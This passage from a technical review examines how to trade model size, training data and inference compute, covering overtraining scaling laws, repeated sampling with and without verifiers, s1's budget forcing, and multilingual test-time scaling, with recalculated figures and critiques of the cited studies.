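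Training a model far past the usual 20 tokens per parameter is called overtraining. Sardana and colleagues tested whether it keeps working by training 47 models with 150M to 6B parameters. The error was still falling at the highest ratios they tried, which were 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at most 1,000 for the others. But it fell more slowly than the formula predicts when fitted only to ordinary training runs. Their calculation also assumes one answer per request, so it includes the compute for inference but not the accuracy that extra samples can add.

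### Choosing the size for k samples

In April 2026, Roberts and colleagues added the number of samples, k, as a third choice alongside N and D. They set one budget for training and one for inference:

6ND ≤ C_train

2Nk ≤ C_inf

Since 2N is the compute for one token, C_inf is the budget per token of the answer, and using all of it allows k = C_inf/2N samples. With the same budgets, a model ten times smaller can therefore be trained on ten times as many tokens and sampled ten times as often. Because the budgets are separate, the method finds the best model for a given pair of budgets but doesn't determine how to divide compute between training and inference. Snell and colleagues' exchange rate addresses that division.

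Roberts and colleagues forecast performance in two ways. The loss forecast adds a term G/k^γ to Chinchilla's formula, borrowing the power law that coverage follows as samples increase. With both budgets fully used, the formula becomes

E + A/N^α + B(6N/C_train)^β + G(2N/C_inf)^γ

The A term falls as the model grows, and the B and G terms rise. Chinchilla's version has no G term, so adding it lowers the best model size. More training compute shrinks the B term but doesn't change the G term, so if the inference budget stays fixed, the best size approaches a ceiling as training compute grows. Near that ceiling, almost all extra training compute should go into more data.

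The accuracy forecast predicts pass@k directly. It assumes that the chance of a correct sample varies across questions according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. It estimates both from Chinchilla's formula and then calculates

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

where B is the Beta function. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, a sample is correct 20 percent of the time on average, and ten samples give a pass@k of 46 percent.

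Under both forecasts, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the accuracy forecast calls for an even smaller model and more tokens per parameter. To test the forecasts, Roberts and colleagues took 85 existing models and trained 21 overtrained ones with the same setup, covering 5M to 901M parameters in all. Forecasts fitted to the 85 existing models were off by an average of 2.8 percent for loss and 8.4 percent for accuracy on the overtrained ones. Both were somewhat too optimistic, which fits Sardana and colleagues' finding that the gains from extra data slow down.

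### One budget worked through

Roberts and colleagues report results for a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, enough for one sample from a 1B model. Dividing by 6N and 2N gives what each model size can have:

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37M | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 |
| 455M | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2.2 |
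| 901M | 4.7 billion | 5 | 1.1 |

The best overtrained model was compared with the best model under ordinary Chinchilla scaling on eight tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. Three other tasks are sets of science questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other four, each with 1,000 short items. The scores are pass@k.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
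|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37M) | 0.3% (901M) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |
| Knowledge recall | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Causal reasoning | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) |

The overtrained model did better on every task, by factors of about two to six. The 37M model was best on six of the tasks, and an even smaller model may do better. At this budget, a smaller model would need more than 120 billion training tokens, the most any model in the study received.

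The larger models had disadvantages besides their size. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, this training budget suits a model of about 460M parameters, and only the LAMBADA baseline is that size. The others had 5 to 11 training tokens per parameter and could draw only one or two samples.

Fine-tuning on the three sets of science questions raised the scores, and the overtrained models kept their lead. On SciQ, with the fine-tuning method that worked better on that set, the best overtrained model scored 66.8 percent and the baseline scored 57.6 percent. The forecast optimal amount of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, which Roberts and colleagues link to earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

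Fine-tuning can also make repeated sampling less useful. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* finds that longer training with the standard objective can lower pass@N, and that limiting the model's confidence helps. A model that keeps giving the same answer gains little from more attempts. When an audience member raised this problem at a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts replied that the scaling law doesn't model how much fine-tuning to do.

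### Pass@k without a checker

Roberts and colleagues calculated these scores without sampling any answers. For each question, they took the probability p that a model assigns to the one listed answer and computed 1 − (1 − p)^k. This helps explain why the science scores are so low. Guessing among ARC-Easy's four options would score 25 percent, but here the model has to produce the wording of the right answer.

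The scores also assume a check that makes no mistakes and takes no compute. Suppose the 37M model answers some question correctly in 3 percent of samples and the 455M model in 20 percent. The table shows how often each would return a correct answer with the sample counts above (the formula allows fractional counts such as 2.2). With an imperfect check, the system returns the first answer that passes.

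| Check | 37M model, 27 samples | 455M model, 2.2 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 56% | 39% |
| Accepts 5 percent of wrong answers | 34% | 38% |
| None, one answer returned at random | 3% | 20% |

So a check that accepts one wrong answer in twenty would reverse the result. The compute spent on checking would also reduce the small model's lead. A 1B verifier would use the whole inference budget to read a single candidate.

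Without a checker, the usual way to choose among samples is majority voting, which mostly fails on the questions where the small model needs many attempts to get a right answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data (2026)* tested voting over 32 samples on GSM8K, using only questions with both right and wrong samples. Voting picked a right answer 99.7 percent of the time when most samples were right, but 19.3 percent of the time when most were wrong, slightly worse than picking a sample at random.

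Small models can gain little from voting over many samples on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a small Qwen model got 31.8 percent of a set of hard science problems right both with one sample and with a vote over 64. A small Llama model improved from 25.2 to 30.5 percent, a small gain for 64 times the compute.

Roberts and colleagues also assume that each question has a single correct answer. If several answers are correct, counting only one understates p, and votes split among them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested this on 126 causal reasoning problems, many with more than one valid answer. With the two fine-tuned models, voting stopped improving after 16 samples, while using a program to select valid answers kept improving results up to 32. With the untuned model, the program beat voting by 10.3 points at 32 samples. Such a program is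 possible here because fixed rules determine whether an answer is valid.

### Running out of data, or stopping early

Overtraining needs a lot of text. The forecasts extend to a training budget of 10^25 FLOPs, for which the 20-token rule gives a model of about 290B parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. A model a tenth of that size would need 58 trillion tokens to use the same budget, nearly four times the 15 trillion used for Llama 3 8B. Some developers already overtrain heavily. Liquid AI trained its 350M-parameter model LFM2.5-350M on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter, which Roberts said in the talk is near the forecast trend.

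When data is limited, the advice can reverse. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, find that on a fixed dataset the best model size keeps growing with the training budget, if training repeats the data and is adjusted to prevent overfitting. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOPs, they extrapolate to about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla would recommend, spread over several models whose predictions are combined. Their formula doesn't include an inference budget, so it doesn't show how much repeated sampling would reduce the best size.

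A developer can also keep the model the same size and stop training early. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) found that an early version of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, solved as many HumanEval problems within eight samples as the finished model did with one. The early version used 92 percent less training compute, or 85.5 percent less after counting the samples drawn during training to decide when to stop. The fully trained model did better with the same number of samples, so stopping early saves training compute but does not give the best results for a given inference budget.

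The saving also shrinks with use, because every question takes more compute. Let r be the share of the full training compute that the early version used, and λ the factor by which sampling multiplies the compute per question. Amer and colleagues calculate that stopping early pays off as long as

tokens served ≤ 6(1 − r)/(λ − 1) × training tokens

With r = 0.4, λ = 8 and 3 trillion training tokens, the limit is 1.5 trillion tokens served. The 6 in this formula is the assumed ratio of compute per training token to compute per inference token. At the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter for training and 2 for inference, the ratio is 3, which halves the limit to about 0.77 trillion. For the TinyLlama example, with r at about 0.08 and eight samples, the corrected limit is about 40 percent of the full run's roughly 2 trillion training tokens. Stopping early would therefore save compute only up to about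 0.8 trillion tokens served, and only for tasks with tests that can pick out the working program.

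## Longer reasoning by budget forcing: s1 and its tests

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest recipe that makes a model more accurate as it uses more thinking tokens. They built s1, a 32B model released in January 2025, by fine-tuning an existing model on 1,000 worked examples. They then controlled the length of its reasoning by inserting a few words, a method they called budget forcing.

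"s1: Simple test-time scaling" started with 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics, and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to write a reasoning trace for each. It removed the questions that Qwen2.5 7B or 32B answered correctly and picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. The 1,000 traces average about 4,700 tokens, and only 53.6 percent are correct. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the five passes over the data took about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, roughly what s1 uses to answer 10,000 competition problems.

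### Cutting off and extending

The model writes its reasoning, then an end-of-thinking marker, then its answer. It generates each token from all the text so far, so it continues from inserted text just as it does from its own. Budget forcing uses this in two ways.

- To shorten the reasoning, software counts the thinking tokens. At the limit it inserts the end-of-thinking marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model writes an answer based on the reasoning it has.
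- To lengthen the reasoning, software watches for the end-of-thinking marker. When the model produces it, the software removes it and writes "Wait" in its place, and the model continues from there. After a set number of extensions, the software lets the marker stand.

In one example, s1 counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two, and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

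Muennighoff and colleagues judge any method of controlling length by three measures, calculated from several runs at different lengths. Control is the share of runs that stay within the chosen token limits. Performance is the best accuracy in any run. Scaling is the average slope over every pair of runs a and b, where b uses more thinking tokens than a and f is accuracy:

(f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

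Suppose runs with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 thinking tokens score 20, 40, 50 and 50 percent. The slopes between the six pairs of runs average 6.8 points per 1,000 tokens, although the last doubling added nothing. Steep gains at short lengths dominate the average, so a good scaling score doesn't show that a model benefits from thinking longer than it normally would.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared these methods on AIME24:

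| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Step limit stated in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length (two runs only) | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Resampling until the reasoning fits the limit | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

s1 couldn't count its own tokens reliably, even after training to do so. When the prompt limited the number of steps, it wrote fewer but longer ones. Resampling did worse as the limit rose, probably because short chains tend to be the ones that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones therefore doesn't show what longer reasoning would do for a given problem.

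### What "Wait" added

The next table gives the accuracy of s1 and s1.1 in percent. Muennighoff and colleagues released s1.1 a week after s1, using the same 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and extensions | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, none | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, "Wait" once | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| s1, "Wait" twice | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
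| s1, "Wait" four times | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
| s1.1, none | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| s1.1, "Wait" once | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 62.6 |
| s1.1, "Wait" twice | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |

The headline scores for s1 rose from 50.0 to 56.7 percent on AIME24 (two more problems out of 30), from 92.6 to 93.0 on MATH-500 (two more out of 500), and from 56.6 to 59.6 on GPQA (six more out of 198). No single setting in the table produces all three higher scores. Four extensions gave the best AIME24 result but lowered the MATH-500 score below its starting point.

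Some of the gain came from cutting reasoning off. A few of s1's chains fall into endless loops, and a limit of about 30,000 thinking tokens forces the model to give its best guess. That limit alone raised the score on MATH-500 to 93.0 and on GPQA to 57.6. Extending the reasoning with "Wait" added nothing more on MATH-500 and two points on GPQA.

The AIME24 gain is within the noise. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two versions of their model whose AIME24 scores differed by one problem, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. Even greedy decoding gave different scores from run to run, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it. The three extra problems solved on AIME25 are some further evidence that "Wait" helped s1, but s1.1 gained nothing on either set.

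On AIME24 the gains flattened out at six extensions, and suppressing the marker too often can trap the model in repetitive loops. The choice of inserted word mattered little. With two extensions, "Hmm" did as well as "Wait" on MATH-500 and GPQA and solved one fewer AIME24 problem. Suppressing the marker without inserting any word was worse than not extending the reasoning, and lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.0 to 90.2 percent.

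### One long chain or many shorter ones

Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-32B, the model they had fine-tuned to make s1, and took a majority vote. The vote never matched s1's accuracy, and they took this as support for sequential over parallel compute. But only s1 had been fine-tuned. On AIME24 the original model scored 26.7 percent with one answer and s1 scored 50.0 percent without any extension, so fine-tuning accounts for 23 points of the 30-point gap between the original model and s1 with "Wait". The comparison therefore doesn't show whether one long chain beats many short ones.

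Muennighoff and colleagues also compared longer chains with more samples using the same model. They had s1 write 16 chains per AIME24 problem and combined them either by plain voting or with REBASE, the tree search from the Llemma experiments. REBASE scaled better than voting and better than lengthening a single chain. However, its token counts leave out the 34B PRM, which is about as large as s1 and would roughly double the compute. Lengthening a single chain was also limited by the context window, the most text the model can process at once. When the prompt allowed up to 512 steps, 12 of the 30 responses exceeded this window, and accuracy dropped sharply.

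Later studies of the question disagree. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), prompts such as "Wait" and "Think more" first raised accuracy and then lowered it. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting over several independent chains was up to 22 percent more accurate than extending one. In *The Sequential Edge*, by contrast, chains that built on earlier attempts beat parallel voting with the same token budget in 95.6 percent of configurations across five open models and three benchmarks, by as much as 46.7 percent. The procedures may explain part of the conflict, since building on an earlier attempt gives the model something to revise, while "Wait" only stops it from finishing.

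### Most of the curve comes from cutting off

The best-known result from s1 is a graph in which accuracy rises steadily with thinking tokens. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025; not the Wu of the Llemma experiments) shows that most of the graph's points come from runs that end the reasoning early, and only the last few come from runs that extend it.

Wu cut off the outputs of s1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B at various lengths on AIME24. Accuracy rose with the length limit along the same curve for all four, including the two Qwen models, which had no training on long reasoning traces. Their correct answers began to fail once the limit was about 100 tokens shorter than the solution needed. s1 tolerated larger cuts and could still answer some problems correctly with a third of its original output, because long traces often repeat or recheck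 work already done. The curves measure how much accuracy a model loses by answering too early, so the highest accuracy they can reach is that of the uncut model.

Extending the reasoning gave no steady gain. s1's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Earlier on, it had alternated between two problems, solving only one of them after the first "Wait" and only the other after the second. Without the answer key, nobody would know when to stop. The other models mostly repeated themselves:

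| Model | AIME24, no "Wait" | One "Wait" | Two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 99% |

After the second "Wait", 87 percent of DeepSeek-V3's responses were word-for-word copies of the previous one, often introduced by a phrase such as "Let's re-check this". A much higher temperature reduced the copying but lowered accuracy for most of the models.

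For these four models, Wu added "Wait" to a finished response and sent the whole conversation back, whereas s1 intercepts the marker in the middle of the reasoning. The differences are also smaller than the noise between studies. Qwen2.5-32B scores 13.3 percent in Wu's test and 26.7 percent in Muennighoff and colleagues' table, a gap of four problems.

A simple calculation shows how "Wait" can help at first and then stop helping. Suppose each "Wait" corrects 10 percent of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of its right ones. A model that starts at 40 percent accuracy gains four points from the first "Wait", and a model that starts at 80 percent loses two. With more extensions, both approach 67 percent, where the corrections and new mistakes cancel out. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* gives a related explanation for the decline, that extra thinking increases the variance of the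 outputs.

Results on other models are mixed. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, an ICLR 2026 blog post by Taveekitworachai and Patipatanakul, tests budget forcing across model families, non-reasoning models and alternative keywords, and finds that it helps in some cases but not others. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that budget forcing leaves the accuracy of a 14B DeepSeek model about the same and can lower that of a 70B one. The paper instead proposes stopping the reasoning once the model is certain enough of its answer, which saves tokens. *Thinking Long, but Short*, by Metel, Cui and colleagues, also finds that accuracy can fall and the model can become unstable as the induced reasoning gets longer. It proposes Min-Seek, a method that keeps accuracy stable over a wide range of lengths without extra training.

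### Models that learn how long to reason

Wu contrasts s1 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Training rewarded correct final answers, and the responses grew longer as accuracy improved. This did not require inserting "Wait", and at test time the model can use as many tokens as it needs, up to its maximum length.

Reinforcement learning usually has a length limit too, because long responses take a lot of compute to generate during training. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found that the model learns this limit. They trained three small models, including Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. A response that reached the limit without an answer earned no reward. The next table shows accuracy on the 60 problems of AIME24 and AIME25, averaged over 16 samples per problem.

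| Token limit at test time | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before this training | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After training with an 8k limit | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

The trained model is far ahead of the original with a limit of 8k tokens but far behind with a limit of 64k. At the 64k limit, it uses only about 6,200 tokens on average, while the original uses about 27,300. A developer who tested both models only at the training limit would pick the trained model, which can't make use of more compute.

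Adding "Wait" did not fix this. Zavidnyi and colleagues used it up to four times on a version trained with a 4k limit. The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME accuracy at the 64k limit stayed the same. The model improved by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5 points on coding problems.

Cutting the original model off and forcing an answer did help at short budgets. With a 4k limit, that raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 on coding and 56.2 on GPQA, because the original model almost never finished within the limit. (GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would supply some of that gain.)

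The way training examples end affects when a model stops reasoning. When Zavidnyi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, it scored 83.0 percent on AIME at the 64k limit, slightly above the original. When they instead cut longer solutions off at 4,096 tokens, forced an answer and trained on the correct ones, the model learned to stop early and scored 40.4 percent. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the opposite effect on length when they trained a version of s1 on examples cut off at 4,096 tokens with no answer added, which left 74 percent of the examples without an ending. That version used 20,721 thinking tokens per AIME24 problem instead of 6,984 and solved 30 percent of the problems instead of 50.

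Training a model with a token limit hurts performance less on tasks where long reasoning adds little. On GPQA, the version trained with an 8k limit was 2.2 points behind the original model at the 64k limit and used 4,560 tokens per question instead of 11,150. On coding problems, it was 1 point behind and used about a fifth of the tokens.

### Model size against thinking tokens

s1 came in one size, so it can't show whether a small model that reasons longer can match a larger one. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, tested s1.1 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters on MATH-500, with output lengths from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy improved with more reasoning time and then flattened out. They didn't match the sizes on FLOPs.

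Results from two other papers allow a rough comparison. *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing model weights, includes scores for an uncompressed Qwen3 1.7B forced to answer at several thinking-token limits. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the same kind of scores for s1.1-32B. The last column is this report's own calculation, assuming 2 FLOPs per parameter for each thinking token allowed.

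| Model | Thinking tokens allowed | MATH-500 | FLOPs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1k | 74.2% | 0.35 × 10^13 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4k | 82.4% | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16k | 90.0% | 5.6 × 10^13 |
| s1.1-32B | 1k | 75.0% | 6.6 × 10^13 |
| s1.1-32B | 2k | 83.4% | 13 × 10^13 |
| s1.1-32B | 8k | 85.4% | 52 × 10^13 |

With 16,000 thinking tokens, the 1.7B model scores 15 points higher than the 32B model does with 1,000, using slightly less compute. This is not a clear win for the small model, because the two models differ in training as well as size. Qwen's developers built Qwen3 with a thinking mode, while s1.1 is an older model with 1,000 reasoning examples added. Wang and colleagues' scores are also low. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 94.4 percent for s1.1 without a limit, above the 90.2 percent the 1.7B model reaches with up to 32,000 tokens.

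The AIME results have the same problem. Qwen3.5-4B solved 79 percent of the 60 problems from the two years, using about 27,300 tokens, or 2.2 × 10^14 FLOPs, per problem. s1.1-32B solved 32 of the 60, or 53 percent. If it used as many tokens as s1, about 7,000 per problem, each answer took 4.5 × 10^14 FLOPs. The 4B model is a year newer, and its developers' training probably explains much of its lead. The 4B model's compute is also somewhat understated, because the formula leaves out attention.

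Longer reasoning can fail to help a model that has been compressed too heavily. *ThinkBit* also tested Qwen3 1.7B with its weights reduced to around two bits each, and one such version scored 41.4 percent with both 1,000 and 16,000 thinking tokens.

Using thinking tokens better can also narrow the gap between smaller and larger models. *Plan and Budget* (Lin et al., 2026) reports that its method of budgeting reasoning made a distilled 32B model as efficient as a distilled 70B one without retraining. The smaller model is from the Qwen family and the larger from Llama, so size is again not the only difference.

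### Time and hardware

Separate candidates can run in one batch, but the tokens of a single chain can't. Wang and colleagues timed s1.1-32B on MATH-500, comparing one chain with a vote over several chains of the same length:

| Thinking tokens per chain | One chain | Several chains with voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 75.0% in 96 seconds | 79.4% in 97 seconds |
| 2,048 | 83.4% in 158 seconds | 86.2% in 159 seconds |
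| 4,096 | 84.9% in 281 seconds | 88.3% in 285 seconds |
| 8,192 | 85.4% in 420 seconds | 89.6% in 428 seconds |

Running more chains in parallel adds almost no time. Voting over chains of 2,048 tokens is more accurate than a single chain of 8,192 tokens and takes well under half the time. When both approaches reach about 83 percent accuracy, parallel voting is 1.6 times faster but uses about 21,600 tokens, compared with 2,500 for the single chain.

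Memory explains the difference. At each step, the processor loads all of the model's weights, which take 64 GB for a 32B model, and writes one token for every chain. The stored results for one chain of 1,024 tokens add only 0.25 GB. A step therefore loads about 64.25 GB for one chain and 68 GB for 16 chains, which gives 16 times as many tokens for 6 percent more memory traffic. The advantage shrinks as the number of chains grows. With 64 chains, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy improved only slightly and each step took a little longer.

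Speculative decoding uses the same idle capacity to speed up a single chain. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the output is the same as if the large model had written it alone. With s1.1-7B drafting for s1.1-32B, a chain of 1,024 thinking tokens took 56 seconds instead of 96. Combining this with 16 parallel chains gave 82.3 percent in 57 seconds. A 3B version of s1.1, with 32 chains and a 0.5B draft model, reached 72.4 percent within 10 seconds. That is less than three points below the 32B model's single 1,024-token chain, in about a tenth of the time.

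These timings apply to a computer that answers one question at a time. A large server keeps its processors full by handling hundreds or thousands of requests together, and Wang and colleagues say that the number of tokens is then the right measure of computation. By that measure, parallel voting would need about nine times as much computation as the single chain to reach the same accuracy.

Adding processors is an inefficient way to speed up one long chain. Zhao and colleagues measure processor time per token as the number of processors times the response time, divided by the tokens generated. When they split a distilled 14B model across four processors, it answered only 1.7 times faster on average, so each token used about 2.4 times as much processor time. The 1.5B models ran slower on several processors than on one, probably because the processors spent too much time synchronizing. Speculative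 decoding with a very simple word predictor reduced both response time and processor time per token, although its effect on processor time was harder to predict for the 14B models. They conclude that the method with the fewest FLOPs isn't always the best one to run. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting resources such as tokens, verifier calls and time separately when they can't be converted into one another, because a single "budget" figure doesn't show which of them a method saves.

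## The same comparison in 55 languages

Translation differs from mathematics in that no program can check the answer and the model has to work outside English. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, varied only the language. They gave small models the same mathematics problems in up to 55 languages and compared three ways of using extra inference compute.

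The benchmark, MCLM (Multilingual Competition Level Math), has four parts. GPT-4o translated 99 MATH-500 problems and the 30 AIME24 problems into all 55 languages, and a program checks the numerical answers. The third part has up to 27 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 38 languages, using the official translations. The fourth has about 30 problems per language from national and regional contests in 11 languages. These contest problems differ between languages, so the scores on them are weak evidence of how language affects performance.

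The generators are the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Two of the methods use 72B verifiers from the same family. In best-of-N, an outcome verifier picks one of 2, 4 or 8 answers. In the step-by-step search, the generator writes several candidates for the next step and a PRM keeps the best one. The third method, budget forcing, needs no verifier but requires a model that reasons at length. Son and colleagues trained one, MR1-1.5B, by fine-tuning a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on about 120,000 examples with questions and solutions in 14 languages and the reasoning in English.

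### How the budgets were made equal

For k answers, a generator with G parameters and a verifier with V parameters, the budget is

k × (2G × 921 + 4V)

where 921 is the average number of tokens in an answer. With the 1.5B generator, eight answers come to 2.4 × 10^13 FLOPs, which also pays for 8,192 thinking tokens. The largest search, with five steps and eight candidates per step, comes to 2.7 × 10^13.

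So the formula counts almost none of the verifier's compute. It includes 4 FLOPs per parameter for each answer, although the verifier has to process every token of that answer. Snell and colleagues, whom the paper cites for the factor of 4, applied it per token. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a 72B verifier uses 1.3 × 10^14 FLOPs to read one 921-token answer, 48 times what the 1.5B generator used to write it. Best-of-8 then takes about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOPs, or 44 times as much as budget forcing with 8,192 tokens.

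Including the verifier's reading in the compute changes Son and colleagues' first main finding, that thinking models have no clear advantage at similar FLOPs. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, best-of-N scored 35.8 percent and budget forcing 35.2. With the verifier's reading included, the thinking model reached the same score on about a fortieth of the compute. The comparison doesn't isolate the method, though, because MR1 had extra training that the best-of-N generator lacked.

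The tie is also hard to confirm because the paper's per-language tables leave out best-of-8's scores on the two olympiad parts. Budget forcing was ahead on the two translated sets. To reach 35.8 overall, best-of-8 would have had to average about 33 percent on the olympiad parts, where a single answer averaged 19 percent and the PRM search about 29 percent.

### Accuracy in English and elsewhere

The table shows the largest budget for each method. The figures for the other 54 languages come from removing English from the published averages.

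| Generator and method | MATH, English | MATH, other 54 | AIME24, English | AIME24, other 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, one answer | 67.7% | 45.6% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.5B, best-of-8 | 76.8% | 55.9% | 36.7% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B, PRM search | 72.7% | 53.2% | 23.3% | 15.9% |
| MR1-1.5B, budget forcing | 71.7% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 24.1% |
| 7B, one answer | 83.8% | 69.1% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| 7B, best-of-8 | 86.9% | 74.4% | 26.7% | 25.7% |
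| 7B, PRM search | 75.8% | 68.3% | 23.3% | 22.0% |

The PRM search did worse than best-of-8 everywhere, and on MATH the 7B model scored lower with it than with a single answer. The limit on answer length may be the reason. The budget allows 128 tokens per step, so five steps hold 640 tokens, fewer than an average answer needs.

Son and colleagues' second main finding is that the gains shrink outside English. With budget forcing, going from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens raised the AIME24 score by 20 points in English and by an average of 1.94 points across all languages, or about 1.6 points excluding English. Best-of-8 raised the 1.5B model's AIME24 score by 17 points in English and 3.5 points elsewhere.

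But both English gains come from the same 30 problems and amount to five or six extra correct answers. Over the same range of budgets, Dutch gained 27 points and Catalan 23, while Czech, Latvian and Romanian each lost 20. Swings like these are mostly noise, and the English gains may be too. The small average gain in the other 54 languages is stronger evidence than the large gain in English.

The other best-of-N results don't show this gap between English and other languages. On MATH, best-of-8 added 9 points in English and 10 elsewhere for the 1.5B model, and 3 points in English and 5 elsewhere for the 7B model. On AIME24, the 7B model gained 6.7 points in English and 5.6 elsewhere. (The paper's text reports a rise to 36.7 percent for the 7B model in English, but its table shows 26.7.) So the gains are clearly smaller outside English only for the 1.5B models on the hardest translated problems.

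### The 1.5B model against the 7B

On MATH, the 1.5B model with best-of-8 sampling scores 7 points below a single answer from the 7B model in English and 13 points below it in the other languages. It ties or beats the 7B model in only four of the 55 languages: Malayalam, Somali and the two written forms of Chinese, where it leads by one question in each. In Persian, best-of-8 raises the 1.5B model's score from 38 to 39 percent, while the 7B model scores 75 percent with a single answer.

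On AIME24 the 1.5B model catches up with the 7B model, mostly because the 7B model also does badly. With best-of-8 sampling, the small model ties it outside English and beats it in English by five problems out of 30. By the paper's count, four answers from the 1.5B model take about as much compute as one from the 7B model, but they take 42 times as much when the verifier's input is included.

MR1 gives a fairer test because it uses no verifier. With 4,096 thinking tokens, it needs about as much compute as one answer from the 7B model, and it averaged 22.2 percent on AIME24, compared with the 7B model's 20.1 percent. This is the only case here where the small model scores higher at equal FLOPs, and its training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning probably explains much of the advantage. On MATH, MR1 used twice the 7B model's compute and still scored 10 points lower.

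### Do the same questions get solved in every language?

A model can score equally well in two languages while solving different questions in each. To measure this, Son and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement between judges, and treat each language as a judge that marks every question solved or unsolved. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

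κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model solves half of the questions in every language. Its results in any two languages would then match on half of the questions by chance. If they match on 80 percent, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The paper concludes that extra compute doesn't improve consistency, but on MATH, best-of-8 raised kappa slightly, from 0.56 to 0.61 for the 1.5B model and from 0.61 to 0.67 for the 7B model. On AIME24, kappa fell for the 1.5B model, and budget forcing left it low, between 0.32 and 0.37. Stronger models had higher kappa on MATH with one answer, at 0.71 for GPT-4o mini and 0.88 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

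The paper's other measure, the standard deviation of scores across languages, is nearly useless on AIME24 because the test has only 30 problems. Even if every language had a true accuracy of 20 percent, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the measured values run from about 5 to 8.

### Weak generators, weak verifiers or misread questions

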